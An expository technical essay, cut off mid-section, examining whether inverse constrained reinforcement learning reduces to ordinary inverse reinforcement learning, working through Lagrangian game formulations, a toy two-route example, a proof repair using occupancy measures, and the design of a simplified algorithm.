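# Whether inverse constrained reinforcement learning reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning

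## Reward learning, constraint learning and three meanings of "reduces"

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring, from an expert's behaviour, which constraint the expert obeys. The learner is given the reward that the expert pursues. When the expert passes up available reward, the learner infers that a constraint forbids the higher-reward behaviour and tries to recover that constraint. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is older and has a much larger literature, starts from the same kind of demonstrations but assumes no constraint and tries to infer the reward.

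*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a cartoon of two bridges. An agent earns more reward the faster it reaches a goal, and the lower bridge is quicker. A lion sits on that bridge in the real world but not in the simulator where the agent trains, so an agent that simply maximises reward will learn a route that leads it to the lion. The expert takes the upper bridge, and from this apparently wasteful choice the agent can infer that the lower bridge is off limits, without being told why.

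In 2024 Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth argued in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inverse constrained reinforcement learning is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with added complexity. Yue, Wang and colleagues replied in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the simpler method needs less data but can become unsafe when the task changes. "Reduces to IRL" can mean at least three things, and how much the two papers disagree depends on which is meant.

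### Decisions under a constraint

A Markov decision process describes an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, collects a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return is

J(π, r) = the expected value of r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

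where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest J(π, r). The notation keeps the reward as a separate argument because J can score a policy under any function of states and actions, and because it is linear in that function: J(π, r − λc) equals J(π, r) − λ·J(π, c) for any number λ. Most of the algebra in this dispute comes down to that one identity.

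A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function c(s, a), which scores how much each state-action pair counts against a constraint, and a limit on expected total cost. The agent now has to

maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ limit.

The discussion from here on uses one small example. An agent can reach its goal by a shortcut, with a total reward of 10 and a total cost of 1 per episode, or by a detour, with a total reward of 7 and no cost. An agent that considers only reward takes the shortcut, but the expert prefers the detour.

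If the limit is zero and costs are never negative, the constraint is hard. The agent may never enter a state-action pair with a positive cost, so it cannot take the shortcut. A positive limit gives a soft constraint, which limits only the average cost. With a limit of one half, the best policy in the example takes the shortcut in half of all episodes and earns 8.5 on average, though each shortcut episode has a cost of twice the limit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a soft constraint allows very costly states if the agent seldom reaches them. Anwar and colleagues consider only hard constraints, arguing that safety rules and physical laws are often of that kind.

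The standard way to solve a CMDP is to turn the constraint into a price. Take the expression

J(π, r) − λ·(J(π, c) − limit)

and suppose that an opponent may choose any λ ≥ 0 so as to make it small. Against a policy that breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and the opponent can push the expression down without bound by raising λ. Against a policy that respects the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves J(π, r). So a policy that does as well as possible against this opponent is a solution of the constrained problem. Exchanging the order of the two choices and using linearity gives the Lagrangian dual:

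min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of J(π, r − λc) + λ·limit.

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Fixing it leaves an unconstrained problem with the penalised reward r − λc, which any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can be used to solve. Exchanging the order could in principle raise the value, but Yue and colleagues cite a result that it does not when r and c are bounded and some policy stays strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). That result shows that the two problems have the same value, but it does not establish whether their policies also match.

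In the example with a limit of zero, the shortcut is worth 8 at λ = 2, and the agent still takes it. At λ = 4 the shortcut is worth 6, so the agent takes the detour, which earns 7. The dual reaches its minimum, also 7, at every λ from 3 upwards.

Nobody has to guess that 3 in advance. The algorithm in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) starts λ at zero, then repeatedly solves for a policy and adds to λ a step size times J(π, c) − limit, never letting λ fall below zero. The multiplier therefore rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when the cost is below the limit. With a step size of 2, λ in the example goes from 0 to 2 to 4 and stays there, because at 4 the policy takes the detour and its cost equals the limit. A penalty weight fixed beforehand isn't adjusted this way. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties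 in Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example from outside reinforcement learning, a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. No fixed penalty in the sweep hit the target, but the Lagrangian method did across a broad range of step sizes.

### Learning a reward

Given a decision process without its reward and demonstrations from an expert policy π_E, IRL looks for a reward under which π_E is optimal. Stated this way, the problem has far too many solutions. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) points out that every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, and Kim and colleagues add that the zero reward is often the only one that makes a real expert exactly optimal.

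Many current methods therefore ask for something else, a reward that best tells the expert apart from other policies. They set this up as a game between two players:

min over π of max over f of J(π_E, f) − J(π, f).

One player chooses a reward f from a class of candidates, looking for one under which the expert outscores the learner. The other chooses the learner's policy π and tries to close that gap. In practice, an outer loop updates f and an inner loop runs reinforcement learning on it. If the policy player reduces the gap to zero for every f in the class, and the class contains the true reward, then the learner does as well as the expert on the true reward without having identified it. Good imitation is therefore a weaker result than finding the right reward, and the same distinction will apply to constraints.

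Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and co-authors introduced in 2008, narrows the choice by assuming that the expert is noisily rather than perfectly optimal. In a deterministic environment the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so that better trajectories are likelier but worse ones remain possible. The learner then picks the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. As a game this becomes

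min over r of max over π of J(π, r) + H(π) − J(π_E, r)

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a bonus for randomness.

In the two-route example, with rewards of 10 for the shortcut and 7 for the detour, the model gives the detour a probability of 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%, which makes an expert who takes it every time very hard to explain. Subtracting 6 from the shortcut's reward leaves 4 against 7 and raises the detour's probability to about 95%. Subtracting more always raises it further and improves the fit to the data, which is one reason such methods add a regulariser to keep the learned function from growing.

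Plain IRL does not use a reward that the learner already knows. The variant to compare with ICRL keeps the known reward r and learns only a reward correction Δr, which is added to r to make the expert optimal. Yue and colleagues call this inverse reward correction (IRC). In the example, Δr is −6 on the shortcut and zero on the detour.

### Learning a constraint

Scobee and Sastry kept the maximum-entropy model but took the reward as given and inferred the forbidden state-action pairs. Their example is a generic car model that includes speeds up to 500 km/h. A particular car on a particular road will never be seen above the speed limit, which is evidence of a constraint. A constraint removes every trajectory that includes a forbidden pair and spreads the lost probability over the rest, so the best constraint is the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration.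 Forbidding the shortcut raises the detour's probability from 5% to 100%.

The method worked through discrete state-action pairs and needed to know how the environment behaves. Anwar and colleagues removed both restrictions by training a neural network ζ(s, a) whose output lies between 0 and 1: near 1 for a permitted pair and near 0 for a forbidden one. The cost is 1 − ζ. Training then goes round a loop:

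1. Solve a constrained problem with the current cost. The policy maximises the known reward, plus an entropy bonus, while a multiplier keeps expected cost under a limit.
2. Run the resulting policy and collect its trajectories.
3. Compare them with the expert's. The update raises log ζ on the pairs that the expert visits and lowers it on those that the learner visits, so pairs common to both roughly cancel out.
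4. Return to the first step with the new cost, and go on until the two sets of trajectories pull equally hard and the update vanishes.

Suppose the network initially permits everything. In the first round, the policy takes the shortcut but the expert's data contain only the detour, so the update pushes the shortcut's cost up towards 1. In the next round, the policy incurs that cost, the multiplier rises past 3, and the policy switches to the detour. The policy now matches the expert's data, so there is nothing left to correct. A larger map takes more rounds, because each time a region is forbidden, the policy switches to the next-best route that the expert also avoids.

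Although Anwar and colleagues want hard constraints, they set the limit to a very small positive number, because the network's output never quite reaches 1 and a limit of exactly zero would leave no admissible policy. They also add a term that pulls ζ towards 1, because without some such term the trivial answer of forbidding everything the expert did not do fits perfectly well. They make several cost updates per policy, since solving the constrained problem again after every small change in the cost is slow. For these updates they reweight the old trajectories, and they stop once the reweighted distribution has drifted too far. Recent work keeps the same basic two-part structure. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), for instance, alternates between training a classifier to separate the learner's states from the expert's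 and training a policy to maximise reward under the constraint the classifier defines.

Kim and colleagues wrote the procedure down as a single formula, and that formula is what the later argument is about. They ask for a policy that collects as much reward as possible while being at least as safe as the expert under every cost function in a given class:

minimise J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) ≤ 0 for all c in the class.

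Attach a multiplier to the constraint, and the objective becomes J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) + λ·(J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)). Gather the expert's terms and the learner's terms by linearity, rearrange the order of the choices, and the result is

max over c, max over λ, min over π of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc).

The method has three nested levels. The innermost runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the penalised reward. The middle level searches for a λ that makes the policy respect the current constraint. The outermost searches for the constraint c that the learner violates most relative to the expert. The whole procedure is the IRL game with a constrained solver in place of the plain one, and Kim and colleagues concede that the constrained solver can take more computation than plain reinforcement learning.

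The formula uses the expert's own cost, J(π_E, c), as the limit, whereas Anwar and colleagues use a small fixed number. The expert therefore satisfies the constraint whatever c the outer loop proposes, so the constrained optimum can never earn less than the expert. Kim and colleagues also show that, if the true cost lies in a convex and compact class, one of the learned constraints yields a policy whose true cost exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks towards zero with more iterations. They do not guarantee recovery of the true cost. If two constraints differ only in places the expert never goes, the demonstrations may give no way to choose between them.

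Hugessen and colleagues start from the observation that λ and c occur only as a product in the three-level formula, so a separate search for λ looks redundant if the class of costs contains every positive multiple of each of its members.

### What "reduces" might mean

The most modest claim is that both methods yield the same policy on the source task, where the demonstrations were made. Hugessen and colleagues make this claim and support it with a theorem about the two objectives and with benchmark results, though they do not claim that IRL is better in every case. Yue and colleagues largely accept it, provided the correction can take whatever values it needs, and even prove a better bound for IRC on the number of samples required. In an older objection, *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed that for some CMDPs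 any reward that IRL can infer may have optimal policies that break the constraint. They did not assume a known reward, but knowing r does not obviously remove the difficulty, since a correction still turns the problem into an unconstrained one.

Hugessen and colleagues make a stronger claim, that their learned cost equals the one from ICRL up to a multiplicative constant. This holds in the two-route example. A correction has to take at least 3 off the shortcut, and a cost under a limit of zero can be any positive number, so some multiple of one gives the other. The claim can fail if we add another forbidden route that earns 15. Corrections of −4 and −9 on the two shortcuts explain the expert's behaviour, and so do equal costs of 1 and 1, but no constant turns one pair into the other. The methods could still agree, since corrections of −9 and −9 also work, but the demonstrations don't guarantee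 it, and two training runs with different regularisers could easily produce functions that differ by more than scale. Liu and colleagues raise a more practical doubt. Getting a cost from a corrected reward requires the right multiplier, and finding it amounts to solving the original constrained problem, so it is unclear whether going through IRL saves any work.

The most important claim is that both methods behave alike when the task changes, because people want to learn constraints largely so that they can reuse them. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, had already argued that an explicit unsafe set is more useful than a "softened" penalty in safety-critical settings, and that a constraint shared across tasks helps generalisation. Yue and colleagues apply this argument to IRC: a penalty that was just large enough in the source task can be too small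 in a target task where the forbidden behaviour earns more reward. Hugessen and colleagues argue that nothing is lost if the user treats the learned function as a constraint in the new task and solves for a new multiplier. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Hugessen and colleagues also advise against carrying the correction over unchanged, which is the practice Yue and colleagues criticise.

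Two further results complicate the claim. Lindner and colleagues proved that a single penalty shared between tasks can be infeasible even when the rewards are known. Kim and colleagues reply that this result does not apply to their method because they rescale the learned constraint separately for each task, which is much like choosing a new multiplier. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that ICRL approximates the set of states from which failure has become unavoidable, rather than the set of failures. That set depends on the dynamics, since a fast car cannot stop where a slow one can, so a learned cost may be wrong in a new environment however carefully someone chooses the multiplier.

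## The case for reduction: a learned cost can absorb the Lagrange multiplier

Hugessen and colleagues base their case on a theorem with two parts. The first is that dropping the Lagrange multiplier from ICRL leaves the value of the game unchanged, which can be proved in a few lines under a mild condition. The second is that the resulting game is an instance of IRL. This part needs stronger assumptions, and its published proof contains a fixable mistake.

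### Dropping the multiplier

Hugessen and colleagues start from the three-level game of Kim and colleagues and strike out λ, which leaves a two-level game:

max over c, min over π of J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c).

The innermost step is the same in both games. Given a penalised reward, the policy player finds the best policy for it. The payoff is minus the expert's shortfall, which is the amount by which the expert falls short of that policy. Solving either game means finding a penalised reward that makes this shortfall as small as possible.

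The first claim of Theorem 4.1 is that the two games have the same value if the class of costs is a convex cone, meaning that it contains all sums and non-negative multiples of its members. The proof consists of two inequalities. The three-level game is worth at least as much as the two-level one because λ = 1 is always an available choice. It is worth no more because, for any c and λ chosen in the three-level game, the product λc is also in the class, so the cost player in the two-level game can choose it directly.

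The argument never adds two costs together, so it doesn't need convexity. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a blog post that applies the method to a small driving robot, accordingly states the condition as closure under positive scaling alone.

The two-route example shows why the condition is there. Treat each route as a single action, worth 10 for the shortcut and 7 for the detour, with an expert who always takes the detour. Suppose costs must lie between 0 and 1, as in the classifier of Anwar and colleagues. The cost player's best option is to assign a cost of 1 to the shortcut and 0 to the detour. The shortcut is then worth 9 and the detour 7, so the expert falls short by 2 and the two-level game has value −2. The three-level game has value 0, because a multiplier of 3 or more makes the penalty large enough to cancel the shortcut's advantage. If costs can take any non-negative value,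 the cost player can assign the shortcut a cost of 3 or more directly, and the two-level game also has value 0.

The example doesn't need a full cone, since a class of costs between 0 and 5 would also work. Yue and colleagues' restatement of the reduction requires only that the reward correction be able to equal −λ*c*, where λ* and c* are the optimal multiplier and cost of the three-level game. But λ* is unknown before training, so the safe choice is a cone, which allows any multiplier.

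Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction gives up Kim and colleagues' guarantee on the safety of the learned policy. That guarantee assumes a compact, and therefore bounded, class of costs. The reduction assumes a cone, which is unbounded if it contains any cost other than zero, so no useful class of costs satisfies both theorems. Hugessen and colleagues reply that the guarantee often fails to hold anyway once a deep network represents the cost. That seems fair as a description of practice, but the simpler method still lacks a theoretical result that the more complicated one has, at least in small problems.

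The algebra also depends on how the constraint's limit is set. In the Lagrangian dual, λ multiplies the limit as well as the cost. Kim and colleagues set the limit to the expert's own cost, J(π_E, c), which scales in proportion to c, so λ appears only next to c in their formula. With a fixed positive limit, such as the small number that Anwar and colleagues use, there is also a term λ·limit that a rescaled cost cannot absorb. This term disappears if the limit is zero.

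The theorem covers a single task. Kim and colleagues' multi-task game uses one cost for all tasks but a different multiplier for each. A single learned function can absorb one multiplier but not several different ones. The learner could fit a separate function for each task, but it would then give up the shared constraint that the multi-task data were meant to reveal.

### What equal values establish

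Equal game values are weaker evidence than they may seem. Hugessen and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from the formulas. The policy player can always copy the expert, which makes the payoff zero, so neither game's value can exceed zero. Each value is exactly zero if some cost in the class makes the expert optimal. Any two cost classes that can explain the expert therefore give the same value, however little they have in common. Suppose one learner can only penalize the shortcut and another can only reward the detour. A penalty of 3 and a bonus of 3 both bring the value to zero, but the two learners have found different costs, and adding a third route to the map would expose the difference.

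Besides establishing the equation, the proof shows how the solutions of the two games correspond. If the class of costs is closed under scaling, then the penalised rewards r − λc, over all allowed c and λ, are the same set as the penalised rewards r − c. Each of these rewards gives the expert the same shortfall under both methods. So a pair of c and λ solves the three-level game exactly when the product λc solves the two-level game.

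They also receive the same information about how large the penalty should be. In the algorithm of Kim and colleagues, the multiplier λ changes by a step size times J(π, c) − J(π_E, c), the learner's cost minus the expert's. In the two-level game, the derivative of the payoff with respect to the scale of the current cost, with the policy held fixed, is the same difference. A learner that adjusts the cost by gradient steps therefore already adjusts its scale, using the signal that would otherwise update the multiplier. Dropping λ removes the separate step size for the scale and the inner loop that updates λ many times for each change in the cost.

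Those things might still matter in training. Hugessen and colleagues ask whether an explicit multiplier gives a smoother optimisation landscape than one absorbed into the cost, and they treat this as an empirical question. On their benchmarks, the version without a multiplier did at least as well overall.

Even if both methods find the same penalised reward, that reward may not distinguish the expert's policy from others. With a penalty of exactly 3, both routes are worth 7, so a policy that always takes the shortcut earns the same penalised reward as the expert's. The theorem concerns the value of the game and does not resolve such ties, which can be unavoidable with soft constraints.

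### From the two-level game to IRL

The two-level game already looks much like IRL. If f is the penalised reward r − c, the payoff is J(π_E, f) − J(π, f), the same as in the IRL game. But the order of play differs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents the IRL game as min over π, max over f, so the policy player minimises over the worst case that the reward player can produce. In the two-level game, the cost player's choice is on the outside. Calling one game an instance of the other therefore requires showing that the order makes no difference.

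For this, Hugessen and colleagues add assumptions. The set of policies Π must be compact, which roughly means that it is bounded and contains its own limits. Rewards and costs must come from the same class F, and every function in F must be a weighted sum of d fixed features:

f(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_dφ_d(s, a),

where each feature φᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and the weights can be any real numbers. Nobody needs to know the features; they only have to exist. Under these conditions the theorem's second claim is that any solution of the IRL game over the class F − r, the set of all functions f − r with f in F, also solves the ICRL game.

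The proof starts by replacing policies with vectors. Let ψ(π) be the list of the d expected discounted feature totals under policy π. Because J is linear in the reward, J(π, f) is the inner product of ψ(π) with the weights of f. Instead of choosing a policy, the policy player can be thought of as choosing a point in the set Ψ of all achievable vectors ψ(π), while the cost player chooses a weight vector. The payoff is linear in each choice. Sion's minimax theorem then allows the two players to swap places, provided that both sets are convex and one of them, here Ψ, is also compact. After the swap the IRL game has become the two-level game. Since F contains every multiple of its members, the scaling argument turns that into the three-level game. (The appendix also reverses the sign of the payoff along the way, which does no harm because F contains the negative of each of its functions.)

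One difficulty, which Hugessen and colleagues do not mention, is that the known reward r drops out of the IRL game in the theorem. By assumption, r belongs to the vector space F, and subtracting a member of a vector space from every element gives back the same space, so F − r = F. The game is therefore plain IRL over F, even though knowing the reward was what distinguished constraint inference from IRL.

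The same assumption also allows a degenerate solution. If r is in the class of costs, the cost player can choose c = r. The penalised reward is then zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal, the expert's shortfall is zero, and the game reaches its highest possible value. In the example, this cost is 10 for the shortcut and 7 for the detour. It is useless as a constraint because it heavily penalises the expert's own route, but by the theorem's standard it is as good a solution as a cost of 4 on the shortcut alone. It corresponds to the all-zero reward in plain IRL, which also makes every policy optimal.

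Requiring non-negative costs does not rule out a cost that makes every policy equally good. The cost in the example is already non-negative, and in problems where r can be negative, adding a large enough constant to the cost makes it non-negative. The penalised reward is then the same constant for every state and action, so all policies have the same value in an infinite-horizon discounted problem.

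None of this is an objection to the reduction itself, because the three-level game over the same class has the same degenerate solution, with c = r and λ = 1. The problem is the class, which is so rich that the known reward cannot rule anything out. But this does make the theorem less useful for understanding learned constraints, because the solutions the two methods share include a "constraint" that forbids nothing in particular.

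The theorem holds if a "solution" is an equilibrium, in which the cost and the policy are best replies to each other. It is not enough for the cost alone to be a best reply. If the policy player in the IRL game copies the expert, the payoff is zero for every cost, so every cost is a best reply, including c = 0. But with c = 0 the shortcut is worth 10 and the expert's shortfall is 3, so this cost does not solve the ICRL game. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* defines a solution as an equilibrium, and Hugessen and colleagues presumably intend the same, but in their proof they check only that the payoff is the same in both games.

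### A mistake in the proof and how to repair it

The swap of the two players depends on Ψ being convex. To show that Ψ is convex, the appendix defines V₁ as the set of totals that policies can achieve on the first feature, V₂ as the set for the second, and so on. It then describes Ψ as the product of these sets, which would mean that any achievable total on one feature can be combined with any achievable total on another.

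The two-route example refutes that. If one feature is 1 on the shortcut and the other is 1 on the detour, their totals can be read as the shares of episodes in which the agent takes each route. Each share can range from 0 to 1, so the product of the two ranges is a full square. Its corner (1, 1) would require an agent that takes both routes in every episode. Only vectors whose shares add up to 1 are achievable, and they form a line segment across the square. The segment is convex, but that doesn't follow from the convexity of the square, since a convex set can have non-convex subsets.

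The argument's citation is also wrong. To support the claim that each feature's set is convex, the appendix cites work on value functions, which give the expected return from each possible starting state. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Taïga and colleagues, 2019) proves that the set of all value functions in a finite problem is compact and connected, but states that it is not convex in general. This doesn't matter for a single feature averaged over starting states, because a compact, connected set of real numbers is an interval, which is convex. With several features, a compact, connected set need not be convex.

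The standard repair uses occupancy measures. The occupancy measure ω of a policy records the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair, scaled so that the frequencies sum to 1. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the classical result that in a finite problem the achievable occupancy measures form a convex polytope, the solution set of the Bellman flow equations:

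Σₐ ω(s, a) = (1 − γ)·μ(s) + γ·Σ P(s | s′, a′)·ω(s′, a′), for every state s,

where μ is the distribution of starting states, P gives the transition probabilities, and the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s′, a′). In words, the frequency of being in a state equals the frequency of starting there plus the discounted frequency of arriving from elsewhere. These equations are linear in ω. If two occupancy measures satisfy them, so does any weighted average of the two.

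The average also corresponds to a policy. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) quotes the textbook theorem that stationary stochastic policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one. Dividing ω(s, a) by the total frequency of state s recovers the policy. Each feature total is, up to a constant factor, the sum of ω(s, a)·φᵢ(s, a) over all pairs, so Ψ is a linear image of the polytope. The polytope is compact and convex, and linear maps preserve both properties, so Ψ is compact and convex, as the proof requires.

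Averaging two policies directly does not generally average their values, as an example from Dadashi and colleagues shows. An agent can wait, which gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged, or leave, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, always waiting is worth 0 and always leaving is worth 1. A policy that leaves with probability one half at each step is worth about 0.91, well above the midpoint of 0.5, because the agent soon leaves anyway. Averaging the two occupancy measures instead gives a policy that leaves with probability 1/11 at each step and is worth exactly 0.5. Liu and colleagues make the corresponding point about constraints, that expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the policy.

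The repair also works in some other settings. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) includes the matching lemma for problems with a fixed number of steps, where policies may act differently at each step. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) extends the result to continuous states under continuity assumptions, but only for a finite set of actions. This extension does not cover the experiments of Hugessen and colleagues, who test their method on simulated robots with continuous actions.

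The repair also needs a stronger assumption about policies than compactness. The set that contains only "always shortcut" and "always detour" is compact, but it has no policy whose feature vector lies between those two. It is enough for Π to contain every stationary stochastic policy, but a family of neural-network policies of fixed size usually doesn't include them all.

The theorem's conclusion about values does not depend on the faulty step. The cost player can secure a payoff of zero when moving first by choosing c = r, and the policy player can do the same by copying the expert. Neither can do better, so both orders of play give the same value, and proving this requires no minimax theorem. The assumptions that allow the degenerate solution therefore also make the claim about the order of play trivial.

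Convexity starts to matter when the class of costs is too narrow to cancel the known reward, for example if the learner can assign a cost to the shortcut but not to the detour. In such cases the repaired argument yields a more useful theorem than the printed one. It covers finite problems with all stationary stochastic policies and any convex cone of costs, whether or not the cone contains r. The payoff is linear in the occupancy measure and in the cost, the polytope of occupancy measures is compact and convex, and the cone is convex, so the order of play can be reversed without changing the game's value. IRL over the penalised rewards r − c therefore has the same value as the two-level game and, by scaling, the same value as ICRL. In this version the known reward does restrict the candidates.

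### The simplified algorithm

The resulting method is an ordinary adversarial IRL loop with the known reward added. In the driving experiment in *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, the known reward is the robot's speed, the demonstrations come from a controller that keeps to the right-hand lane, and the learned term has to account for whatever in the demonstrations speed alone doesn't explain. Training follows the same loop as ICRL, except that the policy step runs ordinary reinforcement learning on r − c, with no limit to enforce and no multiplier to adjust.

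In the two-route example, the cost starts near zero, so the policy takes the shortcut. The comparison with the expert's data then raises the shortcut's cost past 1, the upper limit for a classifier, and then past 3. At that point the detour becomes the better route and the policy switches to it.

Hugessen and colleagues train the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that includes an entropy bonus. The cost network has two hidden layers of 64 units and takes one gradient step for every 5,000 environment steps, which gives the policy time to adapt to each change. They tune only the cost network's learning rate, choosing between two values for each environment. They also add several components to this basic loop, each to address a difficulty that the multiplier or its usual implementation had handled implicitly.

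One of them is the output of the cost network, which should not be negative because a cost should only discourage behaviour. This makes the cost easier to interpret and reuse. Earlier methods kept it non-negative with a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, but a bounded output cannot absorb a multiplier. As a baseline, Hugessen and colleagues clip a linear output to the range from 0 to 20 and rescale the rewards by their running mean and variance. They concede that clipping breaks the cone condition, but under the weaker requirement of Yue and colleagues, it does no harm as long as the penalty needed stays within that range.

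A second problem with clipping is that outside the range, small changes in the weights don't change the output, so the gradient is zero and the network may stop learning there. The preferred version instead uses a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small factor. The gradient then never vanishes, but slightly negative costs can get through. The leaky ReLU also fits the theorem fairly well. Multiplying the last layer's weights by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the class of networks is closed under positive scaling. The class is not closed under addition, because the sum of two such networks generally needs a bigger network, but the argument for dropping the multiplier doesn't require closure under addition.

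With no upper bound on the cost, something else has to keep it in check. Hugessen and colleagues add an L2 penalty, the average squared cost, and compute it on the expert's data only. The network then minimises

(mean cost on expert data) − (mean cost on learner data) + 0.1 × (mean squared cost on expert data).

The formula in the body of the paper reverses the sign of the comparison relative to the penalty, but the algorithm listing makes the intention clear. The paper penalises only expert data because it assumes the demonstrations are safe, so the true cost there is zero, while elsewhere the cost should be free to grow as large as necessary.

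The penalty also discourages the degenerate solution, a benefit the paper does not claim. Setting c = r gives the detour a cost of 7, and because the expert takes the detour every time, the penalty is 0.1 × 49 = 4.9. A cost of 3 or more on the shortcut alone incurs no penalty. The penalty therefore steers the algorithm towards a sensible constraint, while nothing in the theorem does. This depends on the constraint being hard, however. An expert with a limit of one half takes the shortcut in half of all episodes, so the penalty pulls the shortcut's cost towards zero, although its true cost is 1.

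*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* describes the penalty as a way to prevent the cost from exploding. The penalty can do this only indirectly, because it doesn't apply to the shortcut if the expert never takes it. A policy with an entropy bonus still takes the shortcut occasionally, however high its cost, and each time the update raises that cost a little further. Any limit on the shortcut's cost has to come from the way the network generalises, from the weight decay that Hugessen and colleagues also apply, or from the end of training.

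Hugessen and colleagues also borrow separate critics from Lagrangian methods. A critic is a network that estimates the total a policy can expect to collect after taking a given action in a given state. A Lagrangian method normally trains one critic for reward and another for cost, because it has to weigh them against each other. A plain IRL method would train a single critic on r − c, but the learned cost changes during training while the known reward stays fixed, so that critic would have to keep relearning a mixture of the two. Hugessen and colleagues instead train two critics and give the policy their difference, Q(s, a) = Q_r(s, a) − Q_c(s, a). This is valid because expected return is linear, which the rest of the reduction also relies on. They also found it helpful to leave the cost critic out for the first 500,000 steps.

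The last component periodically resets the network's final layer, because neural networks trained for a long time on early data often adapt poorly to later data. Constraint learning is especially prone to this problem because the environment gives the full reward from the first step, while the learned cost is still near zero. The policy therefore learns the shortcut thoroughly before it has any reason to avoid it. When Hugessen and colleagues combine resets with separate critics, they reset only the cost critic, so the reward critic keeps what it has learned about the unchanging reward.

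Earlier comparisons had found that simple IRL baselines did worse than ICRL. Hugessen and colleagues suspect that part of ICRL's advantage came from features such as the second critic, which are included in a Lagrangian implementation but in principle are unrelated to constraints. If so, some of the improvement attributed to the multiplier came from other parts of the code.

### Using the learned function as a constraint

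During training, the function c is a term in the reward, but Hugessen and colleagues claim that it can still serve as the cost in a new constrained problem with a new multiplier.

Suppose that training ends with a cost of 4 on the shortcut and zero on the detour, and that in a new task the shortcut is worth 15 and the detour 7. Subtracting the learned cost unchanged from the reward leaves the shortcut at 11, so the agent still takes it. If the learned cost is instead constrained to a limit of zero, the multiplier λ rises until the penalty on the shortcut is at least 8, which happens at λ = 2, and the agent takes the detour. The cost's scale from training doesn't matter in this second use, because a new multiplier compensates for it.

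The claim depends on the learned function being equal to the one from ICRL up to a constant factor. Theorem 4.1 shows that every solution of the ICRL game has a matching solution in the simpler game, but it doesn't guarantee that two training runs will reach matching solutions. Kim and colleagues prove that demonstrations can determine the cost up to scale, but under a condition they call strong. It requires as many distinct optimal expert policies as there are state-action pairs, with none a mixture of the others and all limited by the constraint. With a single expert, there is no more reason to believe that ICRL has found the true cost than that IRL has. Hugessen and colleagues did not run an experiment in which the task changes.

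## The case for a separate constraint: what it protects and what it costs in data

The main argument for learning a separate constraint is about what happens when the task changes. Scobee and Sastry made an older argument, that a simple reward plus a few hard constraints often describes behaviour more briefly than one complicated reward.

### A simple reward plus prohibitions

For example, an autonomous car should arrive early and must not hit pedestrians. Scobee and Sastry find it more natural to express the second requirement as a hard constraint than as a penalty. A single reward function would need a collision penalty larger than anything the car could gain from a collision on any journey, whereas a constraint rules out collisions without requiring anyone to set a penalty.

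Forbidding some state-action pairs can leave a state with no allowed moves. In deterministic environments, Scobee and Sastry then also forbid every move that leads to that state, and they repeat this until nothing more changes. A short list of prohibitions can therefore close off a large part of a map.

They tested the idea on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first used ordinary maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. They then held that reward fixed and looked for forbidden one-foot squares that would explain the walks around the obstacle. The method found the obstacle but missed some of its squares and wrongly marked three others. The constraint described the change on the floor separately from the reward, which described what people wanted in both situations.

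The list of constraints is short partly because of how the method searches. Scobee and Sastry add one forbidden state, action or feature at a time and stop when another would barely improve the fit, to avoid the trivial answer of forbidding everything the demonstrators did not do.

Their argument targets plain IRL, which has to explain everything through one learned reward. It is weaker against inverse reward correction (IRC), which also keeps the simple reward and adds a short term to it. In the two-route example, "−6 on the shortcut" takes no longer to write down than "no shortcut". But the correction contains a number, and whether that number is large enough depends on the rest of the reward.

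### When a penalty is too small

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two paths to a goal. In the source task, the shortcut passes through a certain state and earns 10, while the safe path avoids that state and earns 9. The expert always takes the safe path. A learner can infer either that the state is forbidden or that visiting it carries a penalty of 1 + η, where η is any positive number. With η = 0.5, the penalty is 1.5, which leaves the shortcut worth 8.5. Either way, the agent takes the safe path, as the expert does.

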